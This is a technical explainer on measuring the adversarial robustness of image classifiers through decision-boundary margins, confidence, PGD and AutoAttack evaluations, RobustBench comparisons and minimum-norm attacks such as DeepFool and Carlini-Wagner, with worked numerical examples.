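# Measuring the adversarial robustness of classifiers from decision-boundary margins and confidence surfaces

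## Confidence, decision boundary and margin

A classifier is adversarially robust at an input if no small change to that input, however carefully chosen, alters its decision. A classifier can be accurate on ordinary test data without being robust. Deep networks that recognised images almost as well as people changed their decisions after alterations that people could hardly see. Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) set out to explain this observation, made the year before, in *Analysis of classifiers’ robustness to adversarial perturbations*. Evaluators usually measure robustness by attacking a classifier and counting the test inputs that it still gets right. They can also measure how far each input lies from the nearest point where the decision changes, and how the classifier's confidence varies around the input.

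### Logits and confidence

A classifier takes an input x, a list of d numbers such as the pixel values of an image, and computes one raw score for each of K classes. These scores f₁(x), …, f_K(x) are the logits, and the class with the highest logit is the classifier's decision. An example with two input coordinates and two classes is small enough to check by hand:

f₁(x) = 3x₁ + 4x₂,  f₂(x) = 0.

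At x = (1, 0.5), the logit of class 1 is 3 + 2 = 5 and the logit of class 2 is 0, so the decision is class 1.

The softmax function converts logits into positive numbers that sum to 1:

pₖ(x) = exp(fₖ(x)) / [exp(f₁(x)) + … + exp(f_K(x))].

Confidence is the softmax probability of the predicted class. In the example it is exp(5) / (exp(5) + 1) = 0.993. Decisions with a confidence of 0.993 are not necessarily right 99.3 per cent of the time.

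Adding the same constant to every logit leaves the softmax unchanged, so confidence depends only on the gaps between logits. The most important gap is the logit margin, which is the predicted class's logit minus the highest other logit. With two classes, a logit margin of m fixes the confidence at 1 / (1 + exp(−m)). With K classes, that value is an upper limit, and the lower limit is 1 / (1 + (K − 1)exp(−m)), reached when all the other logits are equal. A ten-class classifier with a logit margin of 5 therefore has a confidence between 0.943 and 0.993.

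Two definitions of the logit margin agree on correctly classified inputs but differ on misclassified ones. Asante, Tetteh and colleagues (2026), in *Augmentation-Guided Adversarial Training via Local Stability-Based Sample Selection*, measure the margin from the logit of the true class, so it is negative when the classifier is wrong. Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*, measure it from the logit of the predicted class, so it is positive whether or not the prediction is right.

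The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the two highest logits are equal. In the example, it is the line 3x₁ + 4x₂ = 0, where the confidence is 0.5. With K > 2 classes, the confidence on the boundary can be lower, down to 1/K where all the classes tie.

### Adversarial examples and the perturbation budget

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a monograph on the theory of deep learning, defines an adversarial example for an input x with true label y as a point x + δ that the classifier does not assign to y, where the perturbation δ satisfies ‖δ‖ ≤ ε. The number ε is the perturbation budget, the largest change that the evaluation allows. The double bars stand for a norm, a rule for measuring the size of a change, and two norms dominate the field:

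‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + … + δ_d²),  ‖δ‖∞ = max(|δ₁|, …, |δ_d|).

The ℓ2 norm is ordinary straight-line length. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any one coordinate, so an ℓ∞ budget lets every pixel change at once, as long as none changes by more than the budget. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) gives 8/255 as the most common ℓ∞ budget for CIFAR, a family of benchmark sets of small colour photographs. On a pixel scale from 0 to 1, that is 8 of the 255 steps between darkest and brightest. Neither norm perfectly models what people notice, according to *From Approximation to Emergence*, but a norm and a budget together set an explicit limit on the attacker that other evaluators can reproduce.

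### The input margin

The input margin is the size of the smallest change that alters the decision:

ρ(x) = inf { ‖δ‖ : the decision at x + δ differs from the decision at x }.

The formula uses an infimum (inf) rather than a minimum because the top two classes tie on the boundary itself, and the decision may change only just beyond it. For a correctly classified input, no adversarial example exists at any budget below ρ(x), and at least one exists at every budget above it.

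In the example, the ℓ2 input margin is the straight-line distance from (1, 0.5) to the line 3x₁ + 4x₂ = 0, which is 5 / √(3² + 4²) = 5/5 = 1. *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data* (2026) also gives the change that moves the input to the line. It is the weights (3, 4) multiplied by −5/25, or (−0.6, −0.8), and adding it to the input gives the boundary point (0.4, −0.3).

Under the ℓ∞ norm, the smallest perturbation that reaches the decision boundary instead lowers both coordinates by the same amount t. This reduces the logit margin by 3t + 4t = 7t, so the logit margin reaches zero at t = 5/7 ≈ 0.71, which is the ℓ∞ input margin. With a budget of 0.8, the decision at this point is safe under ℓ2 but unsafe under ℓ∞, so a budget is meaningful only when its norm is specified.

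Fawzi and colleagues average the input margin over a whole data set without regard to the true labels, whereas the traditional margin of a support vector machine is the smallest distance over the training points. *Understanding Adversarial Robustness* (2019) counts the distance as negative when the prediction is wrong. If the distance is counted as positive instead, a classifier gets a higher mean margin when its misclassified inputs lie farther from the decision boundary.

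### The distance formula for linear classifiers

Both calculations divide the logit margin by the fastest rate at which a perturbation can reduce it. For a weighted sum with weights w, that rate is the dual norm of w, which *Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias* (2021) defines as the largest value of |w · δ| over all δ of size at most 1. The dual of the ℓ2 norm is also the ℓ2 norm, which gives the 5 in the example. The dual of the ℓ∞ norm is the ℓ1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of the weights, which gives the 7.

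A linear classifier has logits fₖ(x) = wₖ · x + bₖ, with a weight vector wₖ and a constant bₖ for each class. If it assigns x to class i, its input margin is

ρ(x) = min over j ≠ i of [fᵢ(x) − fⱼ(x)] / ‖wᵢ − wⱼ‖*,

where the star marks the dual norm. With two classes this is the logit margin divided by the dual norm of the weight difference. Ngnawé and colleagues use the same expression for the last layer of a deep network, which is linear in the features that the earlier layers compute.

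With more than two classes, the nearest boundary may not be the one with the class that has the second-highest logit. Suppose we add a third class to the example, with f₃(x) = −9x₁ + 4x₂ + 6. At (1, 0.5) its logit is −1, so class 2 remains the runner-up and the logit margin stays at 5. The gap to class 3 is 6 and the weight difference is (12, 0), so the boundary with class 3 is 6/12 = 0.5 away. The ℓ2 input margin therefore halves, while confidence falls only from 0.993 to 0.991.

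The dual norm also explains how changes too small to see can have large effects. A CIFAR image consists of 3,072 numbers. If the weight difference between two classes is 0.1 or −0.1 for each number, its ℓ1 norm is about 307, and an ℓ∞ perturbation of 8/255 can shift the gap between the logits by 9.6, almost twice the example's logit margin. Random noise is far less effective because most of its contributions cancel. For linear classifiers, Fawzi and colleagues proved that the ℓ2 size of random noise needed to change decisions exceeds the adversarial distance by a factor that grows as √d. In their illustration with 2,500 pixels, the factor was at least 15.

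For a fixed two-class linear classifier, changing the norm multiplies every input margin by the same constant, so the ranking of inputs stays the same. In the two-class example, every ℓ∞ margin is 5/7 of the ℓ2 margin. When the boundary is curved, this ratio can vary between inputs. *Adversarial Robustness Curves* (2019) places points at an ℓ2 distance of exactly 1 from the parabola x₂ = x₁² and finds that their ℓ∞ distances differ from one another.

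### Why confidence does not give the distance

Confidence belongs to the output space, where the unit is a difference between logits. Robustness belongs to the input space, where the unit is a change in pixel values or other measurements. Only the slope of the logits, the rate at which the gap between them closes as the input moves, converts one into the other. Dividing both logits of the example by 5 separates the two quantities:

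| At the point (1, 0.5) | Original logits | Logits divided by 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Logit of class 1 | 3x₁ + 4x₂ | 0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂ |
| Logit margin | 5 | 1 |
| Confidence | 0.993 | 0.73 |
| ℓ2 input margin | 5/5 = 1 | 1/1 = 1 |
| ℓ∞ input margin | 5/7 = 0.71 | 1/1.4 = 0.71 |

Dividing all of a classifier's logits by the same positive number, called the temperature, preserves their order at every input, so the decisions and the decision boundary don't change. This is true for any classifier, linear or not. In the linear case, the division scales the logit margin and the slope by the same factor, which cancels in the formula for distance to the boundary. With two classes, confidence can therefore take almost any value above 0.5 without a change in robustness. Rescaling can still distort the results of attacks and scores that use the softmax output.

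The distance to the boundary can also vary while confidence stays fixed. Asante and colleagues construct a two-class classifier with f₁(z) = A − n(z − x₀) · u and f₂(z) = 0, where u is a direction of length 1. The logit margin at x₀ is A for every n. The worked example is the case A = 5, n = 5, with u pointing from (1, 0.5) directly towards the boundary. The boundary lies at a distance of A/n from x₀, so raising n to 500 in this example moves it to 0.01 from x₀, while the confidence at x₀ remains 0.993.

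Their theorem states that, for any three thresholds, some classifier has a logit margin above the first, a training loss below the second and a Lipschitz constant above the third. The Lipschitz constant is an upper limit on how much a function's output can change per unit of change in its input. A steep slope alone does not make an input easy to attack, because the input's distance to the decision boundary depends on the ratio of margin to slope. Multiplying all logits by 100, for example, multiplies both the margin and the slope by 100 and does not move the boundary.

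A toy problem from Fawzi and colleagues shows that perfect accuracy does not guarantee a large margin either. One class consists of images with a vertical line and the other of images with a horizontal line, and every pixel is also slightly brighter in the first class. A linear classifier that adds up the pixels gets every image right by using the brightness and ignoring the line. With the brightness offset in the paper's illustrations, each image lies at an ℓ2 distance of 0.1 from the boundary. Read as a logit margin, the classifier's score of 0.1 corresponds to a confidence of 0.525. Multiplying the score by 50 would raise the confidence to 0.993, the same as in the worked example, although the images here are only a tenth as far from the boundary.

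*When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) proves that a perturbation can change a classifier's decision only if it moves the logit vector by at least the logit margin divided by √2, in ℓ2 norm. Converting this into a distance in the input space requires an upper bound on how fast the logits change with the input, and a tight bound is hard to get for deep networks.

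### Why deep networks have no such formula

A deep network alternates linear layers with nonlinear functions. The most common of these, the ReLU, returns its input when the input is positive and zero otherwise. Within a region of input space where no ReLU switches between its two states, the logits are linear in x and the distance formula applies with that region's weights. But the nearest boundary point may lie in another region, where the weights are different.

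Adding a single ReLU to the first logit of the example, so that f₁(x) = 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 20·max(0, x₁ − 1.1), is enough to make the formula wrong. At (1, 0.5) the added term is zero, so the logits, the confidence of 0.993 and the slope are unchanged, and the formula still gives an ℓ2 distance of 1. But the logit falls steeply beyond x₁ = 1.1, so the nearest boundary point is now (1.39, 0.41), at a distance of 0.40.

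A procedure that checks each combination of ReLU states may have to solve 2ⁿ linear problems for a network with n ReLUs, as Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) point out in *Reluplex*. The aircraft collision-avoidance networks they studied had 300 ReLUs each, which allows about 10⁹⁰ combinations. Their algorithm avoids most of these in practice, but they also prove that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so no efficient general method exists unless P = NP, which most computer scientists think is false.

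Under the same assumption, *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) shows that no efficient algorithm can even approximate the ℓ1 input margin to within a factor of about ln n for every network, where n is the number of neurons. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) shows that it is also NP-hard to compute the Lipschitz constant of a ReLU network, which is the slope limit an evaluator would divide by. All of these worst-case results rule out an efficient formula that works for every network, but they don't establish how hard the problem is for a particular trained network. In practice, evaluators bound the input margin from above by the size of the smallest successful perturbation an attack has found, and from below by a radius within which a proof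 rules out any change of decision.

Training can enlarge input margins even though no formula exists for calculating them. In adversarial training, an attack perturbs the training inputs within the budget to raise the loss, and the training algorithm then fits the weights to these inputs. In a CIFAR-10 experiment by Asante and colleagues, adversarial training raised the share of test images classified correctly under attack from 0 to 36 per cent and lowered accuracy on unperturbed images from 83 to 74 per cent.

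## Accuracy under attack

Accuracy under attack is the usual measure of robustness. To compute it, an evaluator fixes a norm and a perturbation budget, attacks every test input that the classifier gets right, and counts the inputs that it still gets right. The accuracy under attack is this count divided by the total number of test inputs, so an input that the classifier gets wrong without any perturbation also counts as a failure.

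The attack success rate divides by the originally correct inputs instead. If the clean accuracy, meaning the accuracy on unperturbed inputs, is a and the attack success rate is s, then

accuracy under attack = a × (1 − s).

If a classifier has a clean accuracy of 90 per cent and an attack succeeds on 40 per cent of the inputs it classifies correctly, its accuracy under attack is 0.9 × 0.6 = 54 per cent. Of 1,000 test inputs, the classifier gets 900 right, and the attack turns 360 of those into errors, leaving 540 correct.

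Accuracy under attack and attack success rate can rank classifiers differently. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust image classifiers, lists a CIFAR-10 network with a clean accuracy of 93.69 per cent and an accuracy under attack of 63.89 per cent. For another network, the figures are 87.50 and 63.44 per cent. The first network has the higher accuracy under attack, but attacks succeed on 31.8 per cent of the inputs it classifies correctly, compared with 27.5 per cent for the second.

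### Projected gradient descent

Most attacks try to raise a loss, a number that is high when the classifier does badly on an input. The usual choice is the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the softmax probability of the true class. Its gradient with respect to the input gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Projected gradient descent (PGD) follows this gradient in small steps without leaving the budget. For an ℓ∞ budget ε and a step size α, it works as follows:

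1. Start at the original input x, or at a random point within ε of it.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current point.
3. Move every coordinate by α, up or down according to the sign of its gradient.
4. Project the result back into the budget by clipping any coordinate that has moved more than ε from its original value. For images, also keep every pixel within its valid range.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times, and check whether the decision has changed.

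In symbols, with Π for the projection and L for the loss, each step is

x⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾ = Π[ x⁽ᵗ⁾ + α · sign(∇L(x⁽ᵗ⁾, y)) ].

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), an older and weaker attack, takes one such step of size ε. Under the ℓ2 norm, the attack steps along the gradient itself, and the projection shrinks any perturbation longer than ε to length ε.

The two-class example from the previous section, with logits 3x₁ + 4x₂ and 0, is easy to attack by hand. Suppose the budget is 0.8 and the step size is 0.3. From (1, 0.5), the loss rises when both coordinates fall, so the first two steps lead to (0.7, 0.2) and (0.4, −0.1), and the logit margin drops from 5 to 2.9 and then to 0.8. A third full step would bring the change in each coordinate to 0.9, which exceeds the budget, so the projection stops it at (0.2, −0.3), where the logit margin is −0.6 and the decision has changed. With a budget of 0.7,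 the attack ends at (0.3, −0.2) with a logit margin of 0.1, and the decision does not change. No attack within that budget could change it, because the ℓ∞ input margin is 0.71.

PGD can also miss adversarial examples. The second version of the example in the previous section subtracts 20·max(0, x₁ − 1.1) from the first logit. This leaves the gradient at (1, 0.5) unchanged, so with a budget of 0.5 the attack again moves down and to the left. It gets stuck at (0.5, 0), where the logit margin is still 1.5, but the point (1.5, 0) is also within the budget and has a logit margin of −3.5. PGD finds this point only if it starts where x₁ is above 1.1, which a uniformly random start does 40 per cent of the time. Five random starts would find it 92 per cent of the time.

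Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, examined how much random starts matter for real networks. They ran PGD from 100,000 random points around each of five images from CIFAR-10 and MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. The runs ended at many different points, but their final losses were close together, with no outliers. The researchers conjectured that no attack using only gradients would find much higher losses than PGD, but acknowledged that isolated points with a much higher loss could exist.

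The conjecture has held up fairly well for the kind of network in the original paper. The paper reported 46 per cent accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, and RobustBench lists one of its networks at 44.04 per cent under newer and stronger attacks. The conjecture has held up much worse for many later defences.

### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced many overestimates of robustness to the way researchers used PGD. Its results depend heavily on the step size, which the evaluator must choose. The loss also tends to level off after a few steps, so running many steps does not show that an attack was strong. Standard PGD also does not adjust to whether it is making progress.

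Their replacement, Auto-PGD (APGD), adjusts its own step size, so the evaluator chooses only the number of steps. It starts with a step of 2ε, the full width of the allowed perturbation range, and combines three quarters of each new move with one quarter of the previous one. It checks its progress at fixed checkpoints, which in a run of 100 steps come after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. If fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss, APGD halves the step size and returns to the best point so far. It does the same if the best loss has not improved since the last checkpoint and the step size was not halved there.

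AutoAttack combines two versions of APGD with two existing attacks. An input counts as a survivor only if all four fail.

| Component | Settings | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| APGD on the cross-entropy loss | One run of 100 steps | PGD without a hand-picked step size |
| APGD on a scale-invariant loss | 100 steps towards each of nine target classes | Attempts on other classes besides the runner-up, with a loss that rescaling the logits does not affect |
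| FAB | 100 steps towards each of nine target classes | A minimum-norm attack, which looks for the smallest change that alters the decision |
| Square Attack | One run of 5,000 queries | A random search that uses the network's outputs but no gradients |

CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so nine targets cover every wrong class, including any whose boundary is closer to the input than the runner-up's. Square Attack is included because it can succeed on networks with uninformative gradients, where the other three attacks follow misleading directions.

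Croce and Hein's experiments suggest that the choice of loss matters more than the choice of step size. Across 43 networks trained for ℓ∞ robustness, average accuracy was 54.84 per cent under the best standard version of PGD on the cross-entropy loss and 54.00 per cent under APGD on the same loss. Average accuracy fell to 50.42 per cent when the same standard PGD was used to reduce the logit margin instead, and to 48.53 per cent under APGD with the scale-invariant loss.

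Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. In all but two cases, accuracy was lower than the original paper had reported, and for 13 classifiers the drop was more than 10 percentage points. They recommended AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences and did not claim it was the strongest possible attack.

### Why accuracy under attack is an upper bound

The true robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the classifier gets right and that have no adversarial example within the budget. A successful attack proves that an input has an adversarial example, because anyone can run the classifier on the perturbed input and see the wrong answer. But an attack can also fail to find an adversarial example that exists. Accuracy under attack can therefore overestimate the true robust accuracy but never underestimate it, provided that the evaluator checks that each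 perturbation stays within the budget. Adding another attack can only lower the accuracy under attack or leave it unchanged.

An attack gives an upper bound on robust accuracy, and a proof of robustness gives a lower bound. RobustBench includes a small five-layer network with a clean accuracy of 44.73 per cent and an accuracy of 32.64 per cent under AutoAttack. For 32.24 per cent of the test inputs, a proof shows that no perturbation within the budget changes the correct decision. The true robust accuracy therefore lies between 32.24 and 32.64 per cent. The leaderboard lists no such lower bound for most networks, so the amount by which the attack overestimates their robust accuracy is unknown.

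Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues created the *RobustBench* leaderboard because evaluations of robustness are error-prone and often overestimate it. The leaderboard lists each network's accuracy under AutoAttack next to its lowest known accuracy, which may come from a different attack. On 2 April 2026, the best CIFAR-10 network at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 had an accuracy of 93.68 per cent on clean images and 73.71 per cent under attack. It is a WideResNet-94-16, a very large image network, trained with 300 million additional synthetic images. An ordinary network without adversarial training had an accuracy of 94.78 per cent on clean images and zero under attack.

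AutoAttack itself can overestimate the accuracy of some entries. The second-placed network adds an operation called MeanSparse to the leading network. AutoAttack measured its accuracy at 75.28 per cent, apparently an improvement of 1.6 points. APGD with a differentiable substitute for the new operation, which gives the attack more useful gradients, lowered the figure to 73.10 per cent, below that of the leading network.

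Another entry adds a component based on differential equations to a network whose accuracy under attack was 66.56 per cent. The combination scored 71.28 per cent under AutoAttack, but perturbations computed on the original network and transferred to the new one reduced this to 64.20 per cent. More restarts of Square Attack and APGD lowered the accuracy of a third defence from 18.50 to 7.40 per cent. Most entries have changed far less. For example, a newer attack called MALT lowered the accuracy of one leading network on RobustBench's CIFAR-100 list from 38.83 to 38.77 per cent.

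### Two papers, the same networks, different results

A weaker attack can make a network look considerably more robust. *Exploring the Adversarial Frontier* (Guo, Gong and colleagues, 2024) and Ngnawé and colleagues both list results for the same two CIFAR-10 networks at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. The networks are a WideResNet-28-10 by Wang and colleagues and a smaller ResNet-18 by Sehwag and colleagues.

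| Network | Clean accuracy in both papers | Accuracy under attack, Ngnawé and colleagues | Accuracy under attack, Guo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-10 | 92.44% | 67.31% | 72.35% |
| ResNet-18 | 84.59% | 55.54% | 64.23% |

The first step in comparing such figures is to check that the papers tested the same checkpoints (saved weights). Both papers took these networks from RobustBench, and the clean accuracies match the leaderboard to two decimal places, which on a test set of 10,000 images means the same number of correct answers. Separately trained networks would rarely match so exactly, so the checkpoints are almost certainly the same.

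The two groups used different attacks. Ngnawé and colleagues' figures match the AutoAttack results on RobustBench. Guo and colleagues used only the two versions of APGD, with 50 steps each, and left out the gradient-free Square Attack because they said it made little difference. If they tested all 10,000 images, the gaps of 5.0 and 8.7 points mean that their reduced attack failed to cause misclassification on about 500 and 870 images that could have been misclassified.

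Seven other adversarially trained networks in Guo and colleagues' table also match RobustBench entries by clean accuracy. For six of them, the reported accuracy under attack is between 5.3 and 7.7 points above the leaderboard's. The exception is a WideResNet-34-10, also by Sehwag and colleagues, whose accuracy of 60.27 per cent matches the leaderboard exactly. This entry appears to come from the full AutoAttack, in which case the column mixes two attacks. The entry also reverses a ranking, since the ResNet-18 is 4 points more robust than the WideResNet-34-10 in Guo and colleagues' table but almost 5 points less robust on RobustBench.

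The comparison does not separate the effects of the missing attacks, the smaller number of steps and any unreported differences. But the gaps are about as large as the 6.4 points between first and tenth place on the leaderboard, so accuracies under attack reported in different papers are comparable only if the attacks and their settings match.

### What one accuracy figure leaves out

Even with a perfect attack, accuracy at a single budget leaves out much of what an evaluator may want to know. Suppose two classifiers each get ten test inputs right. The first has an input margin of 7/255 on five of them and 9/255 on the other five. The second has a margin of 1/255 on five and 30/255 on the other five. At a budget of 8/255, both have an accuracy of 50 per cent. At 4/255 the first has 100 per cent and the second 50, while at 16/255 the first has zero and the second still has 50. Accuracy at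 8/255 alone shows neither this reversal nor how close the first classifier's five remaining correct inputs are to failing, but a plot of accuracy over all budgets would show both.

Accuracy under attack also ignores how many perturbations succeed. In *How Many Perturbations Break This Model?*, Olivier and Raj (2022) imagine a defence that removes 99 per cent of the successful perturbations around every input. The defended model's accuracy under a perfect attack would be zero, the same as with no defence. They propose measuring adversarial sparsity, an estimate of how much of the space of allowed perturbations an attacker has to search before finding one that works.

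For ℓ2 budgets, Olivier and Raj pick a random direction and measure the angle between it and the closest successful perturbation of size ε. The sparsity is the average of this angle over random directions. For ℓ∞ budgets, they start from a perturbation that raises or lowers each coordinate by ε at random, and put the coordinates in a random order. The sparsity is the average number of coordinates, taken in that order, that the attacker must be free to change before an attack succeeds. In both cases, higher sparsity means successful perturbations are harder to find. To estimate sparsity, they run a PGD attack restricted to the allowed region and use binary search to find the smallest region in which it succeeds. They usually average over 100 random directions. If the restricted attack misses a successful perturbation, the estimate is too high, so estimated sparsity is biased upward, as accuracy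 under attack is.

The ℓ∞ measure of sparsity is logarithmic, so a small difference in it can reflect a large difference in the number of successful perturbations. Olivier and Raj make the simplifying assumption that k successful perturbations are scattered at random among the 2ⁿ that change each of the n coordinates by ε, and show that sparsity then varies roughly as n − log₂k. Under that assumption, removing 99 per cent of the successful perturbations would raise sparsity by log₂100, or about 6.6 of the 3,072 coordinates in a CIFAR image.

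A case they describe shows why the assumption matters. Suppose a perturbation succeeds whenever it raises one particular coordinate. Half of all perturbations then succeed, so half the random starting points need no change. The other half need a change to that coordinate, which comes on average halfway through the random order. For a CIFAR image, the sparsity would be about 768. If the same number of successful perturbations were scattered at random, the sparsity would be less than 1. Sparsity therefore depends on how successful perturbations are arranged as well as on how many there are.

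With this measure, Olivier and Raj compared strong defences from RobustBench, older defences that attacks had already broken, and undefended networks. Higher accuracy under attack did not necessarily mean far fewer successful perturbations. Many improvements on the leaderboard came from removing the last few successful perturbations around inputs that were already almost robust. Most of the broken defences had not reduced the number of successful perturbations at all, which supports the usual view that they are ineffective. Data augmentation (training on altered copies of the images) increased sparsity without adversarial training, but not enough to raise accuracy under attack.

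### Whether attacks represent ordinary risk

Engineers also use attacks to judge how a classifier would cope with random disturbances such as sensor noise. *How Worst-Case Are Adversarial Attacks?* (Rossolini, preprint, January 2026) tested whether this is justified. It measures how often random perturbations that are similar to the one an attack found, and the same size, also cause an error.

A parameter κ controls how similar the samples are to the attack. The method scales the attack's perturbation to length 1, multiplies it by κ, adds random Gaussian noise, and rescales the sum to the perturbation's original size. At κ = 0 the result is pure noise, and as κ grows it approaches the attack. The directional perturbation risk is the share of these samples that the network misclassifies. Rossolini proposes D^(1/4) as a reference value for κ, where D is the number of input coordinates. This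 is about 19 for ImageNet and about 7 for CIFAR-10.

The study ran six attacks on 2,000 ImageNet images and four pretrained networks, with 256 random samples for each estimate. The results for a ResNet-50 at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 were typical:

| Attack | Attack success rate | Risk at the reference κ | κ needed for a risk of 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 20 steps | 100% | 3.1% | 165 |
| PGD, 5 steps | 100% | 3.6% | 135 |
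| PGN | 100% | 8.0% | 52 |
| MI-FGSM | 100% | 11.8% | 37 |
| FGSM | 90.9% | 14.4% | 33 |
| DN | 99.5% | 17.8% | 26 |

MI-FGSM adds momentum to the gradient steps, and PGN adds noise and a penalty on curvature. DN is Rossolini's own attack, which averages gradients over noisy samples around its current direction. It ranks first partly because it optimises nearly the same quantity that the study uses to rank attacks. The comparison between PGD and FGSM is more informative. PGD succeeded on every image, but its perturbations worked only within a narrow range of directions and were more sensitive to noise than those of FGSM, which failed more often.

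Under the ℓ2 norm, a perturbation at the reference value for ImageNet has only about a twentieth of its length along the attack's direction, and the rest is noise. Noise has little effect on a linear classifier, so such a perturbation would usually change the decision only if the input margin were less than about a twentieth of the perturbation's size. The risk can therefore be low even when an attack succeeds comfortably within its budget.

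Rossolini also compared the risk under DN with the network's confidence on the unperturbed image. At κ = 5, which is close to pure noise, most high-risk images had low confidence, and confident predictions were largely stable. From about κ = 50, many high-confidence images were also at high risk. Confidence may therefore help to identify inputs that are vulnerable to random noise, even where it is a poor indicator of vulnerability to a deliberate attack. For security, the relevant figure is still PGD's 100 per cent success rate, because an attacker with access to the network can compute a direction that works, however rare it is among random perturbations.

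## Measuring the distance from an input to the decision boundary

An attack with a fixed budget shows whether it can change the classifier's prediction for an input, but not how far the input is from the decision boundary. That distance is the input margin. Computing it exactly is intractable for deep networks in general, because the nearest boundary point may lie in any of a vast number of linear regions. Exact solvers exist, but Ngnawé and colleagues put their practical limit at about 100,000 activations. Faster verifiers, which sometimes fail to reach an answer, still struggle with large networks such as WideResNets.

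Minimum-norm attacks settle for an upper bound, so an evaluator can run several of them on the same input and keep the smallest distance.

### DeepFool

DeepFool, which Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard introduced in 2016, repeatedly applies the distance formula for linear classifiers. Let i be the original class, and let gₖ = fᵢ − fₖ be the gap between its score and the score of class k. The ℓ2 version, described by Mickisch, Assion and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks*, works as follows:

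1. At the current point, compute gₖ and its gradient ∇gₖ for every other class k.
2. Pick the class l with the smallest value of |gₗ| / ‖∇gₗ‖₂. This is the class whose boundary would be nearest if the scores were linear.
3. Move to that linearised boundary by adding δ = −gₗ · ∇gₗ / ‖∇gₗ‖₂².
4. Repeat until the decision changes. The perturbation is the sum of all the steps.

For a linear classifier, DeepFool's first step lands on the nearest boundary. In the three-class example from the first section, it would move towards class 3, at a distance of 0.5, rather than class 2, at a distance of 1, although class 2 has the second-highest logit. For ℓ∞ margins, DeepFool moves each coordinate by |gₗ| / ‖∇gₗ‖₁ against the sign of its gradient component.

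Mickisch and colleagues state the formula in terms of class probabilities, but logits are the safer choice. In the two-class linear example, where the confidence is 0.993, DeepFool on the logits takes a step of length 1, which is the exact distance to the boundary. On the softmax probabilities it takes a step of length 14.8, because they are almost flat at such high confidence.

### A circular boundary

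DeepFool can misjudge the distance to a curved decision boundary. Suppose class 1 has the logit g = 4 − x₁² − x₂² and class 2 has the logit 0. The boundary is then a circle of radius 2 around the origin, and the input (1, 0) is at a distance of 1 from it.

At (1, 0), g is 3 and its gradient is (−2, 0), so the first step has length 3/2 = 1.5 and lands at (2.5, 0), where g is −2.25. The decision has changed, so DeepFool stops and returns a distance of 1.5, which is 50 per cent too large. It overshot because g falls increasingly fast along the step.

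Bisection removes this error. The midpoint of the segment from (1, 0) to (2.5, 0) is (1.75, 0), where g is 0.94 and the decision is still class 1, so the boundary lies further out. The next midpoint, (2.125, 0), has g = −0.52 and lies beyond the boundary. After ten halvings, the interval containing the boundary is 0.0015 long. It converges to (2, 0), which is at the true distance of 1. Each halving takes one evaluation of the classifier, so there is little reason to report a DeepFool distance without bisection.

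DeepFool undershoots when it starts outside the circle. From (3, 0), which belongs to class 2, its steps lead to x₁ = 2.167, 2.006 and 2.00001, approaching the boundary at x₁ = 2 without crossing it. Implementations therefore lengthen the perturbation slightly so that the decision changes.

Some methods skip the iteration and use the first ratio, |g| / ‖∇g‖, as an estimate of the margin. This estimate can be larger or smaller than the true distance. The true distance is 1 from both starting points, but the ratio is 1.5 at (1, 0) and 0.83 at (3, 0).

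Training can also raise the estimate without moving the boundary far enough. In *Does simple trump complex?*, Brooks, Davel and Mouton (2025) trained CIFAR-10 networks with losses that reward a larger first-order estimate. At an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, the best network had 49.26 per cent accuracy under APGD on the cross-entropy loss, but only 0.13 per cent under AutoAttack. Almost every test image therefore had an input margin below 8/255.

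### Carlini and Wagner's penalty method

Carlini and Wagner's attack (2017) replaces the requirement that the decision change with a penalty, which makes the minimisation unconstrained, as *Revisiting DeepFool* (2023) notes. In its basic ℓ2 form, the attack uses gradient descent to

minimise ‖δ‖₂² + c · max(0, g(x + δ)),

where g is the original class's logit minus the highest other logit. The penalty disappears once the decision changes. The constant c sets how much the attack is willing to enlarge the perturbation in order to reduce g.

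In the circle example, if c is below 0.5, the minimum lies at a distance of c / (1 − c) from the input. At c = 0.4 this is 0.67, which is still inside the circle, so the attack fails. If c is 0.5 or more, the minimum lies on the boundary, at a distance of 1. An evaluator doesn't know this threshold in advance, so the attack repeats the optimisation for several values of c, raising it after a failure and lowering it after a success. A value far above the threshold also works in theory, but the penalty then determines the optimiser's steps almost entirely, and it may cross the boundary farther from the input than necessary.

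The repeated searches are accurate but slow. *Decoupling Direction and Norm*, the 2018 paper that introduced the DDN attack, compared DDN with Carlini and Wagner's attack on MNIST. It reports that DDN came within 5 per cent of Carlini and Wagner's perturbation size in 100 iterations, while their attack took 54,007. When limited to 100 iterations, Carlini and Wagner's attack always did worse than DDN.

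DDN avoids the penalty by searching at a set perturbation size, which it shrinks when the decision has changed and enlarges when it has not. *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (2021) introduced FMN, which extends this approach from ℓ2 to other norms.

### FAB

FAB, the fast adaptive boundary attack that is part of AutoAttack, uses the same linearisation as DeepFool. At each iteration, it projects both the current point and the original input onto the linearised boundary and moves to a weighted average of the two projections. DeepFool stops once the decision changes, whereas FAB records the distance, moves part of the way back towards the original input, and continues.

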